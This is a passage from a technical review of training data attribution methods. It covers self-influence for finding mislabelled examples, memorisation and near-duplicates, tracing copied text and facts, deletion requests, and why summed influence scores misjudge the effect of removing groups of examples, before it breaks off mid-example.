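Under this approach, the effect of an example does not have to be measured against the noise between separate training runs. The approach needs neither retraining nor the inverse Hessian. But its scores describe only the models near one finished model, which are not the models that other seeds would have produced.

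For an image network on CIFAR-10, the method predicted the results of retraining on random subsets about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the influence function. It did worse on a small language model, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling. They did not test removing single examples, because thousands of such retraining runs would have taken too much compute.

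Sampling error is another source of noise. In one comparison of computing requirements, Kreer and colleagues drew about 2,000 sets of parameters. Even if the draws were independent, a correlation estimated from 2,000 draws would have a standard error of about 0.022, too large to distinguish a true correlation of 0.01 from zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.005, half that correlation, would take about 40,000 independent draws, and more in practice because successive draws resemble each other. But each draw takes far less computation than a training run.

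## Tasks for which a single example is the answer

Correcting labels, tracing a copied paragraph, checking where a fact came from and handling a deletion request all require finding particular training examples, even though training noise makes the effect of a typical example hard to measure. A score for a whole data source might narrow the search, but the person doing the task would still have to find the example.

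### Mislabelled examples

Suppose an annotator has mislabelled a fifth of a batch of images. A group score might show that the batch harms the model, but discarding the batch would also remove the four-fifths that are labelled correctly. Correcting the wrong labels requires knowing which images have them.

A common way to find them is self-influence, the effect of an example on the model's loss on that same example. Using the example's own loss as the target in the influence function gives

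$$\mathrm{SI}(z) = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that a typical clean example has low self-influence because the rest of the data support its label. A mislabelled example has high self-influence because the model has to fit its label without that support. A person then inspects the examples with the highest scores.

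*f-INE* (2025) tested methods for finding mislabelled examples on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, after giving 20% of the training images random wrong labels. Its method, which accounts for training randomness, found on average 3.83% more of the errors than influence functions and 13.85% more than TRAK. TracIn, which does not account for training randomness, performed almost identically to the paper's method.

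Random label errors in handwritten digits are an easy case. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) shows that the ten most harmful training images for one misclassified digit all had wrong labels. For one misclassified chest X-ray, only three of the ten most harmful images were mislabelled, and the others included scans with odd patterns or artefacts. These two examples don't establish error rates, but *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, 2025) reports a related limit from wider experiments. Self-influence detected mislabelled examples well, but no existing influence signal could detect anomalous ones.

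The ranking is therefore a list of examples to check. Deleting the top entries without checking them could make the model worse, because a rare example with a correct label can also have high self-influence and may be useful for training.

### Rare examples and the long tail

Feldman proposed in 2019 that models need to memorise some examples because real data have a long tail, in which many kinds of case are rare but together make up a substantial share of the data. If a training set contains one photograph of an unusual kind of bee, a model can classify similar bees correctly only by memorising that photograph's label. It can't distinguish such an example from a mislabelled one, so it memorises both.

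Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this theory. They define the memorisation of a training example $z$, with input $x$ and label $y$, as

$$\mathrm{mem}(z) = P\big[h_D(x)=y\big] - P\big[h_{D\setminus\{z\}}(x)=y\big]$$

where $h_D$ is a classifier trained on $D$ and the probabilities are over training runs. Replacing $x$ and $y$ with a test image and its label gives the influence of $z$ on that test image. This is the leave-one-out effect on the probability of a correct answer, with the sign reversed.

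To avoid retraining for every example, Feldman and Zhang trained each model on a random 70% of the data. For any example, they could then compare the models trained on it with the models trained without it. They trained 4,000 models for MNIST, 4,000 for CIFAR-100 (a set of small photographs in 100 classes) and 2,000 for ImageNet (a much larger photograph collection).

With 2,000 models, about 600 lack any given example, and the standard error of an estimated influence is at most

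$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{1400}+\frac{0.25}{600}} \approx 0.024$$

Feldman and Zhang counted an influence only if it was between images of the same class and was at least 0.15, which is six times this error. They also required the training image to have a memorisation score of at least 0.25.

| Dataset | Training–test pairs found | Test images affected | Share of test set | Affected by only one training image |
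|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Retraining on CIFAR-100 without the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the affected test images from 72% to 45%. This accounted for nearly all of the drop in accuracy on the full test set, from 76.1% to 73.5%.

This is strong evidence that some examples have leave-one-out effects large enough to stand out from training noise. But for 91% of the CIFAR-100 test images and 97% of the ImageNet ones, no single training image met the criteria. Most of the 18,099 CIFAR-100 training images that passed the memorisation threshold had no large effect on any test image. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same series. More than 80% of the influences were weaker, and in these cases the training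 and test images usually looked very similar but didn't come from the same series.

In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to text. For each of three collections, they trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, and measured how often each model predicted the next token correctly. For most held-out documents, the influence of every training document was close to zero. A few were strongly influenced by one or more training documents, which were usually near-copies. In one pair, the same news report had appeared at two web addresses, and training on one copy raised accuracy on the other by 38 percentage points. These models went through their training data 60 times, far more than is usual for large language models, so the experiment probably overstates how much a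 large model memorises from a document it is trained on once.

### Copied passages

When a language model produces a striking sentence, a reader may want to know whether it is copied and from where. A matching training document lets the reader check the context, the author and perhaps the licence. A high attribution score for a group of documents, such as "fan fiction", would not show whether the sentence was copied.

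*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool built for this purpose. The training text is sorted in advance, so the tool can look up any sequence of words the way a reader finds a word in a dictionary. For each position in the model's answer, the tool finds the longest passage starting there that also occurs in the training data. It keeps the longest and most distinctive passages and retrieves up to ten documents for each. A search through 3.2 billion documents takes about 4.5 seconds.

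Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the output. The tool compares texts and does not measure leave-one-out effects, so the model might have written the same sentence without the document that the tool finds. Exact matching can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name interrupts the match, and the short fragments that remain occur in many files, so the true source stops ranking first for longer snippets.

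### Facts: the document that states and the document that changes

A reader checking a fact needs a document that states it (corroborative attribution), whereas a developer explaining the model's answer needs the documents that made that answer more likely (contributive attribution).

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million web passages, then searched those passages for the sources of 5,415 facts. They used BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rarer words more weight, and TrackStar, a gradient-based method they developed.

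A separate language model judged whether a passage stated the fact. The passage's effect on the answer was tested by giving the finished model one more training step on that passage alone and measuring the rise in the probability of the correct answer.

| | BM25 | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with a stating passage in the top ten | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the first stating passage | 0.687 | 0.338 |
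| Average rise in probability from one step on a top-ten passage | 0.83 points | 2.11 points |

(A reciprocal rank is 1 if the first stating passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on.)

BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the answer two and a half times as much. BM25's mistakes don't fully explain the gap. In a separate test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose.

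Many of TrackStar's passages seem to strengthen general associations. When the model answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor in California with the same first name. The name may have helped the model guess an Ethiopian city.

The extra training step is an imperfect test of which passages the model learned from. If the model learned a fact from a passage early in training, another step on that passage at the end may have little effect. The test also favours TrackStar because it uses gradients from the same finished model. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained on more text, but the two kinds of document remained distinct even for their largest model.

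In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) focus on the document that supports an answer. They used language models to help write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented subjects, trained nine existing models further on them, and asked questions whose answers appeared only in those articles. Because a simple search can succeed by matching the topic, they wrote "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject and style but remove or alter the facts needed for the answer. They used these to train a ranking method to place documents that support the answer above those that only resemble them.

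The new method put a correct source in its top ten 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best of eleven search methods in each setting. With plainly worded questions, the figures were 77.2% and 55.7%. With indirect questions, which shared fewer words with the source, they fell to 17.7% and 12.0%. The ranking method learned from answers with known sources, which an auditor of an ordinary model would rarely have. Li and colleagues say a high rank is evidence that a document supports the answer, but does not prove that the document caused it.

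The top-ranked document depends heavily on the attribution method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on seven language models and found little agreement among rankings based on gradients, the model's internal states, text similarity and shared words. A developer who reports "the" source of an answer should therefore also report the method used to find it.

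### Deletion requests

European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased. An erasure request concerns one person's records. A leave-one-out effect shows how much the model depends on those records, while a score for the hospital or website that supplied them does not. If the model has memorised a record, retraining without it should noticeably change what the model can reproduce.

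Retraining a large model for each request is rarely practical, and Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, report that there is still no general way to erase someone's data from a trained language model. Approximate methods, known as unlearning, alter the finished model instead. But *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that suppressed behaviour can be recovered from independent facts, and that unlearning can damage neighbouring knowledge. Removing the right record may also fail to remove the information if other documents contain it, so someone who wants the model to stop giving out an address needs to find every document that reveals it.

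### When several examples would have sufficed

Copies are the main weakness of the case for single examples. Suppose that $k$ training examples are interchangeable, and that a model gets a test case right only if it has seen at least one of them. If each model trains on a random share $r$ of the data, one copy makes a difference only when all the others are missing, so its influence is about

$$(1-r)^{k-1}$$

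With $r = 0.7$, as in Feldman and Zhang's experiment, each of two copies has an influence of 0.3, but each of three has only 0.09, below their threshold of 0.15. Their counts therefore leave out test images that depend on three or more interchangeable training images. Training on smaller subsets makes copies easier to detect, but with $r = 0.25$, as in the experiments on text, each of ten copies still has an influence of only 0.075. Among the roughly 38,000 news documents with near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the number of near-duplicates and the memorisation score.

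Duplicated text is common in language models' training data. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text a tenth as often. Counts of exact copies understate the repetition because they miss near-copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that 10% of the sequences that occur 32 times in another large collection also have more than 32 near-copies.

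For *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) searched the full training data of three language models for passages of at least 50 tokens that the models had reproduced. In the two large English collections, these passages occurred a median of 10 to 149 times, depending on the model and the prompt. But when a model called Comma wrote without a prompt, 6.6% of its outputs contained a passage of this length that occurred only once in its training data. These were more than a third of the outputs that contained any copied passage of this length.

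How much copies matter depends on the task. Each copy of a mislabelled image needs correcting, so finding one is useful even if there are others. Any reliable document that states a fact is enough to check it, so DataDignity accepts any valid version of the source article. Copies make it harder to decide whom to credit for a passage. If a passage occurs in more than ten documents, OLMoTrace shows a random ten, and the original may not be among them. Even a complete list would not show who wrote the passage first.

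*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* tested the effect of repetition by teaching a language model invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function, and varying how many differently worded documents stated each one. The measure was the share of a fact's $N$ documents that appeared among the $N$ highest-ranked. As $N$ rose from 1 to 50, this share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC.

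Much of this failure came from how the methods calculated their scores. The few tokens that state a fact can get lost among the rest of the document, and the usual loss gives them little weight once the model has learned them. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, then

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

At $p = 0.99$, the usual gradient on the left is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient on the right. When the researchers switched to the log-odds gradient and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, several methods found nearly all the documents about the invented functions. But for a fact stated in 50 documents, a perfect method would list all 50, and their individual scores would not show how many could be removed from the training data before the model could no longer reproduce the fact.

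## Why a group's effect is not the sum of its members' effects

If 50 documents state the same fact, a developer could add up their scores to estimate the effect of removing all 50. Such sums are least reliable for groups of similar examples.

### Why influence scores add up

Give every training example a weight, 1 if the model trains on it and 0 if it doesn't. The target is then a function of $n$ weights, which one can picture as a curved surface. Removing a set $S$ means moving from the point where every weight is 1 to the point where the members of $S$ have weight 0. The influence function replaces the surface with the flat plane that touches it at the starting point. On a plane, the change in height from moving along several axes is the sum of the changes along each axis, so the estimate for the set is

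$$\widehat{\mathrm{LGO}}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\sum_{z\in S}\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta) = \sum_{z\in S}\widehat{\mathrm{LOO}}(z)$$

The effect of retraining without a group of examples need not be linear, so it can differ from the sum of the members' estimated effects. For the two 14s among the ten measurements, the influence estimates sum to −1.8, but removing both changes the average by −2.25. The influence function underestimates the effect of each separate removal by 0.1, which accounts for 0.2 of the 0.45 gap. The other 0.25 comes from the interaction between the two removals. Once one 14 is gone, the other is one of nine measurements instead of one of ten, so removing it moves the average further.

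### How well the sums did on real data

Koh and colleagues tested the sums on groups designed to make the sums fail. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets, covering hospital readmissions, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about chemicals and diseases. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups (slightly fewer for the digits), ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training data. In 1,200 of these groups, the examples had large positive or large negative influence on one of six test cases. The rest were either random or made up of examples that shared a feature value, a class or a cluster. They then retrained the model without each group.

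For every dataset, the rank correlation between the summed scores and the actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, whether the effect was measured on the model's prediction for a test case, the loss on that test case, or the loss on the removed examples. Koh and colleagues had not expected such close agreement, and they found it again in naturally occurring groups, such as the examples written by one crowdworker.

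The design made a high correlation easier to reach. The largest groups were a hundred times the size of the smallest, so ranking them by size alone could put many of them in roughly the right order. Choosing groups for their extreme influence also spread out the predictions. The result is good evidence that summing members' effects can separate groups with large effects from groups with small ones, but weaker evidence that it can rank groups of similar size.

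The sums were much less accurate about the size of the effects. They usually had the right sign but were too small, sometimes by a wide margin. The exception was groups whose removal lowered the loss on the test case, for which the sums could be too large.

The ten measurements show how this exception arises. Suppose the target is half the squared error on a new measurement of 2. The model predicts 5, so the loss is 4.5. Removing both 14s lowers the prediction to 2.75 and the loss to 0.28, a change of −4.22. The slope of the loss at 5 is 3, so the influence function predicts a change of 3 × (−1.8) = −5.4. It overestimates the drop in loss because it makes two opposing errors. It underestimates how far the prediction moves, but it also leaves out the flattening of the loss as the prediction approaches 2, and the second error is larger.

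### The curvature that leaves with the group

Koh and colleagues traced the underestimate to the Hessian. The influence function uses the curvature of the whole training set, although removing a group takes away that group's share of the curvature. A one-step Newton estimate uses only the curvature that remains, and predicts a shift in the parameters of

$$\delta_{\mathrm{Newton}}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(H - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z\in S}\nabla^2\ell(z;\hat\theta)\Big)^{-1}\sum_{z\in S}\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

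For the ten measurements, removing two lowers the curvature from 1 to 0.8, so the estimated shift grows from −1.8 to −1.8/0.8 = −2.25. This estimate is exact because a squared error has the same curvature everywhere. For logistic regression the step is only approximate, but its estimates were close to the results of retraining on the four datasets where the researchers checked it, with the largest errors on hospital readmissions. However, every new group needs its own matrix inversion.

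The estimate is simplest for a group of $m$ identical copies. Let $h$ be the share of the curvature that one copy supplies in the direction in which its removal moves the parameters. Without the $m$ copies, a share $1-mh$ is left in that direction, so the parameters move $1/(1-mh)$ times as far as the summed influence suggests:

$$\text{Newton estimate} = \frac{\text{summed influence}}{1-mh}$$

This holds when the target is a linear model's raw prediction for a test case. If copies are added instead of removed, the curvature grows and the denominator becomes $1+mh$. With $h = 0.08$, the summed influence needs multiplying by these factors:

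| Number of copies | Removing them | Adding them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.56 |

The sum is nearly right for one copy, but for ten it predicts only a fifth of the effect of removing them, because those copies supply 80% of the curvature that holds the parameters in place. The sum overestimates the effect of adding ten more copies by 80%, because the earlier copies have already moved the model in the same direction. Someone who uses summed influence to decide how much similar data to buy will therefore tend to overestimate its effect.

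The same formula shows that summed influences can rank groups in the wrong order. Suppose one group of ten copies has $h = 0.08$ and a summed influence of 1, while another group of ten has $h = 0.01$ and a summed influence of 2. The Newton estimates are 5 and 2.2, so the group with the smaller sum has the larger effect. Koh and colleagues built a dataset like this from repeated points on two perpendicular axes. They varied the points' distances from the origin to make the correction large on one axis and small on the other, which lowered the correlation between the summed and Newton estimates.

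Koh and colleagues also built a case in which the influence function and the Newton step could give estimates with opposite signs. They drew 120 training points in 60 dimensions and picked the 120 pairs of points for which the two methods moved the parameters in the most different directions. They then solved for a test case on which the two sets of estimates were almost uncorrelated. Because they searched for this case deliberately, it shows that sums can fail badly but not that they often do. On the real datasets, the agreement was much better than the theory could guarantee, and they left the reason as an open question. Agreement did improve with a stronger penalty on large parameters, which supplies curvature that remains when training points are removed.

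Sums can also overestimate the effect of removal. In the model that answers "sparrow" only if photographs A and B are both in the training set, removing either one changes the target by −1. The sum for the pair is −2, but removing both changes the target by only −1. The sum underestimates the effect of adding both photographs to a training set that has neither, because each has no effect alone but together they change the target by 1. Sums are usually too small for removal and too large for addition, but that pattern is typical of examples that repeat each other, and examples that depend on each other can reverse it.

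### Correcting each example's own score

One answer to the open question is that much of the error comes from estimating each example's own effect, not from interaction between examples. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) calculate a separate Newton step for each example and add up the results. For logistic regression, this only means dividing each influence score by $1-h_i$, where $h_i$ is that example's share of the curvature, so it takes little extra computation. For the ten measurements, each $h_i$ is 0.1, and each 14 gets a score of −0.9/0.9 = −1, the correct leave-one-out effect. The two scores sum to −2, which leaves only the interaction of −0.25 unexplained.

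Rubinstein and Hopkins trained logistic regression models on images, emails and sound recordings, then removed groups containing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, including random groups and clusters of similar examples. The rescaled sums were close to the retraining results in almost every case, while the ordinary sums were usually too small. On these data, the ordinary sums failed largely because the individual scores were too small. Rescaling matters most when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more, because each example then supplies a large share of the curvature in some direction. With 40,000 film reviews and 512 features, the two methods gave similar results.

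If $1-h_i$ is about the same for every example, the ordinary scores are all too small by about the same factor, so their sums are too small but still in the right order, as Koh and colleagues found. If $h_i$ varies, the order can be wrong. In a cat-versus-dog classification task, the relationship between summed influence and actual effect depended on how the groups were chosen. The summed scores no longer ranked the groups correctly, but the rescaled scores did.

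Rescaling cannot correct for interaction, because the estimate is still a sum. For ten copies with $h = 0.08$, rescaling multiplies the summed influence by 1.09, whereas the Newton estimate multiplies it by 5. Rubinstein and Hopkins's guarantee assumes that different examples affect the parameters in nearly unrelated directions, which is not true of near-duplicates. Their experiments cover only logistic regression, so they don't show how much of the error in a deep network comes from individual scores.

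### Adding a term for each pair

To capture interaction, an estimate needs terms that involve more than one example. Write $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta)$ for the direction in which removing example $i$ moves the parameters, and $p$ for the share of the data removed. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, improve the estimate of the parameter shift by including the next term in its expansion:

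$$\mathrm{LGO}(S) \approx \frac{1-2p}{(1-p)^2}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla f^{\top}u_i + \frac{1}{(1-p)^2 n^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla^2\ell(z_i)\,u_j$$

The second sum combines the curvature of one example with the gradient of another. For copies that make up a small share of the data, the formula multiplies the summed influence by $1+mh$, the first two terms of the series $1/(1-mh) = 1 + mh + (mh)^2 + \dots$. For ten copies with $h = 0.08$, this factor is 1.8, which improves on the plain sum's factor of 1 but is still far below the full series' value of 5.

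Basu and colleagues tested the formula on logistic regression with groups containing 1.6% to 60% of the data. When they removed more than 36% of the handwritten digits at random, the formula's correlation with retraining was almost always more than 40% higher than the ordinary sum's. For groups from a single class, the gain was at least 15% at every size. But for a neural network with two hidden layers, neither estimate had a significant correlation with retraining.

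Heo and colleagues keep the simple estimate of the parameter shift and instead allow for the curvature of the target. If the parameters shift by $\delta$, the target changes by approximately

$$\nabla f^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H_f\,\delta$$

where $H_f$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the target. Substituting the usual estimate $\delta \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}u_i$ gives

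$$\mathrm{LGO}(S) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla f^{\top}u_i + \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}u_i^{\top}H_f\,u_j$$

The first sum is the ordinary influence estimate. In the second, the terms with $i=j$ correct the scores of single examples, and those with $i\neq j$ are the interactions. When the target curves upwards, an interaction is positive if two examples move the parameters in directions that affect the target similarly. If the target is a loss, removing two such examples together raises it by more than the sum of their individual effects when both are helpful, and lowers it by less when both are harmful.

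In logistic regression, the sign of the interaction between two examples with similar inputs depends on their labels. The interaction is positive if the labels agree, so the examples are partly redundant. If the labels differ, it is negative, and adding both examples improves the model by more than the sum of their separate effects. For instance, a photograph of a dog and a very similar photograph of a fish together help the model find the boundary between the classes.

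Heo and colleagues describe the earlier method as having no comparable pairwise structure. That is only partly right, since the formula from Basu and colleagues also contains a sum over pairs. Its terms don't measure how similar two examples' effects are, however, and it treats the target as a straight line. The two methods correct different errors, as the loss on the new measurement of 2 shows:

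| Estimate for removing both 14s | Change in prediction | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Summed influence | −1.80 | −5.40 |
| Corrected parameter shift only | −2.25 | −6.75 |
| Curved target only | −1.80 | −3.78 |
| Both corrections | −2.25 | −4.22 |
| Retraining | −2.25 | −4.22 |

Correcting only the parameter shift makes the loss estimate worse here, because the error it removes had partly cancelled another. Correcting only for the target's curvature gives a closer estimate. But if the target is the prediction itself, which has no curvature, the interaction term is zero and the estimate stays at −1.8, even though the two 14s interact.

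In theory, then, using both corrections should work best. Heo and colleagues compared the options on six combinations of data and model: logistic regression and a small network on handwritten digits, similar small networks on clothing images, concrete-strength data and Parkinson's symptom data, and a larger image network on CIFAR-10. For each combination they formed 50 groups, each containing a random example and those for which the model gave the most similar outputs. The groups had 400 members, or 100 for the small concrete dataset. They retrained the model without each group and measured the change in average loss on held-out data.

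The ordinary sum's rank correlation with retraining ranged from strong on handwritten digits to almost none in the harder cases. Adding the new interaction term gave the highest correlation in all six cases, with a gain of up to 0.67. Correcting the parameter shift as well either made little difference or lowered the correlation substantially. Heo and colleagues' explanation is that a deep network's best parameters need not change smoothly with the weights of the examples, so a second-order estimate of the shift can be unstable. Summed scores from TRAK and TracIn did about as well as summed influence.

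With 50 groups, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.14 when the true value is near zero. A gain of 0.67 is far too large to be due to chance, but small gains could be. The researchers also chose groups of similar examples because existing methods perform poorly on them, so the ordinary sum should do better on groups with more varied members.

### Choosing training data for Llama

Summed scores can also produce a poor training set. If the highest-scoring examples resemble each other, choosing all of them repeats the same lesson and leaves others out. Heo and colleagues therefore choose examples one at a time. Given the set $S$ chosen so far, they add the candidate $z$ with the lowest value of

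$$-\frac{1}{n}\nabla f^{\top}u_z + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i\in S}u_i^{\top}H_f\,u_z + \frac{1}{2n^2}u_z^{\top}H_f\,u_z$$

The first term favours candidates that should lower the loss on their own. The second penalises candidates whose effect repeats that of examples already chosen, and the third corrects the candidate's own score.

They first tried the rule on small networks, choosing from pools of 5,000 images of digits or clothing. When the sets were small, choosing by influence alone selected mostly from a few classes, and the resulting networks did worse than those trained on random images. With the interaction term, the chosen sets were about as varied as random ones and gave a lower test loss than any other method they tried.

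They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the language model Llama-3.1-8B for each of seven tests of mathematics, common sense, science and reading, each time choosing 13,534 training examples from about 270,000 examples of instructions and responses. The average score was 66.85 when they used the interaction term to choose examples, 63.00 when they chose at random and 57.31 when they chose the examples with the highest individual influence. A method that compares the directions of gradients scored 61.17, and two methods that look for examples resembling the test scored 61.09 and 61.82.

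More than two-thirds of the gap between individual influence and random choice came from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, where individual influence scored 19.35 and random choice scored 46.75. Individual influence also did worse than random choice on five of the other six tests, although two of these gaps were under half a point. The interaction term beat random choice on all seven tests and gave the best result on five. On GSM8K it scored 52.69, while both methods based on resemblance scored about 58.

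The comparison with individual influence is a fair test of the interaction term because the two methods used the same gradients and differed only in how they chose examples. It is strong evidence that the individually best examples can make a bad set. The evidence for this particular formula is weaker, because none of the competing methods had an explicit rule for avoiding repetition, and a simpler rule might have achieved much of the same gain.

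### What the linear datamodeling score cannot detect

Most attribution methods still produce one score per example. The linear datamodeling score evaluates these methods by comparing sums of their scores with the results of retraining on random subsets of the training data. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, use subsets of equal size and average the rank correlation over the test cases. *Daunce* (2025), for example, uses 2,000 subsets, each containing half of the training data.

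A high score does not show whether examples are redundant or depend on each other. Suppose an answer depends only on photographs A and B, and that an attribution method gives each a score of one half. Random halves of a large dataset will contain both photographs, only A, only B or neither about equally often:

| In the subset | Sum of scores | Target if either is enough | Target if both are necessary |
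|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rank correlation is 0.82 in both cases, yet removing A from the full training set changes the answer only if both photographs are necessary, not if either is enough. Correct leave-one-out scores can even do badly on the test. If either photograph is enough, both leave-one-out effects are zero, so their sum is the same for every subset and cannot predict how the answer varies between subsets.

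Random subsets also rarely show what happens when a whole group of similar examples is missing. If a behaviour needs only one of ten copies of an example, it disappears only when all ten are missing, which happens in about one random half in a thousand. A test with 100 subsets has less than a one-in-ten chance of including such a case. If a website supplied 1,000 examples, a random half will almost always contain between 450 and 550 of them. A method can therefore score highly on a test that doesn't check its prediction for removing the whole website.

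*Concept-TRAK* (2025), which traces the concepts learned by image generators, describes a collection of face photographs in which many attributes appear in more than half of the images. Removing some of the images with a given attribute has little effect on how readily the model generates it, but the effect rises sharply once enough of them are gone. The paper considers the linear datamodeling score unsuitable for this setting and instead checks whether the top-ranked images contain the concept.

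A low score is ambiguous for another reason. Training noise lowers the correlation even if the predictions are perfect. If $\lambda$ is the variance due to training noise divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and each subset gets $R$ training runs, Vary and colleagues show that the ordinary (Pearson) correlation shrinks from $\rho$ to

$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

The rank correlation shrinks by a similar amount. For an image network on CIFAR-10, the median $\lambda$ was 3.43. With the usual five runs per subset, a perfect method would score only about 0.77 on a typical test image. For a language model on a question-answering task, $\lambda$ was 0.19 and the highest possible score was 0.98. Scores from different datasets are therefore hard to compare unless researchers correct for the noise. Vary and colleagues do this by estimating the noise from as few as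 two runs per subset. The correction does not help with interactions, because those remain however many times the model is retrained.

One alternative is to stop assuming that each example makes a fixed contribution. Let $x_i$ be 1 if a unit of training data is present and 0 if it is absent. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, point out that any target can be written as

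$$v(x) = c_0 + \sum_i c_i x_i + \sum_{i<j}c_{ij}x_i x_j + \sum_{i<j<k}c_{ijk}x_i x_j x_k + \dots$$

An additive method keeps only the first two terms. For the duplicate sparrows, the exact formula is $x_A + x_B - x_A x_B$, and the product term is the interaction that the additive method leaves out. With $d$ units there are $2^d$ possible terms, far too many to estimate separately. Heidari and colleagues instead build the terms from a small set of shared factors, which they fit to the results of retraining on different subsets.

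They tested this on a reasoning task with 24 units of training data, some of which repeated each other while others were useful only in combination. After observing 0.0061% of the possible subsets, their best model predicted the results for new subsets with 89% less squared error than an additive one. The gain was smaller when they fine-tuned a model on factual associations, a task they had not built around interactions. There, the share of the variation explained rose from 0.579 to 0.668, so additive scores already captured most of what the richer model could predict.

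## Finding the set whose removal changes a prediction

Estimating a group's effect requires choosing the group first. A developer investigating a wrong prediction often has no group in mind and must search the training data for a set of examples whose removal would change the prediction.

This is a search for a joint set: either the $k$ examples whose removal changes the target most, or the smallest set that flips the prediction. For a fixed $k$, if the aim is to raise the target, the set is

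$$S_k = \arg\max_{|S|=k} \mathrm{LGO}(S)$$

Trying every set is hopeless even for small problems. The number of ways to choose ten examples out of 300 is

$$\binom{300}{10} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{18}$$

If each retraining took one second, testing every candidate set would take about 44 billion years. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that a close variant of the problem is NP-hard even for linear regression, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Researchers therefore rely mostly on approximate searches.

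### Score, sort and take the top

The most common shortcut has four steps:

1. Train the model once and estimate the effect of removing each example on its own, usually with the influence function.
2. Sort the examples by this score.
3. Take the top $k$. To flip a prediction, go down the list instead, adding up the scores until the total is large enough.
4. Retrain without the chosen examples to see what actually happens.

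Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed this method to check whether dropping a little data would reverse the conclusion of an economic study. In a trial of small loans in Mexico, removing one observation out of 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit. In a study of public health insurance in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the data changed the sign of the effect on some health outcomes. Other results held after the removal of 5% or even 10%. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies the same check to gene activity. A user study of practitioners' preferences also relied on the shortcut.

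If the conclusion reverses after the final retraining, the analyst has proved that it depends on the removed data, however crude the scores were. If it doesn't, removing a different set of the same size might still reverse it.

Even in a large sample, removing a small fraction of the data can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a million normally distributed measurements have an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is 0.001, so the average is 20 standard errors above zero. Dropping the highest 1% of the measurements lowers the average by about 0.027, to −0.007. More data would shrink the standard error but not the effect of dropping a fixed percentage. Broderick and colleagues show that this sensitivity depends on how strong the finding is relative to the noise in the data, and that it can arise without outliers and with a correct model. Finding a small influential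 set is therefore not evidence that its members are faulty.

### Two outliers that hide each other

The shortcut can miss the right set. Suppose we fit a straight line through the origin to six points. The least-squares slope is $\sum xy / \sum x^2 = 60/60 = 1$, and we want to find the two points whose removal lowers it most.

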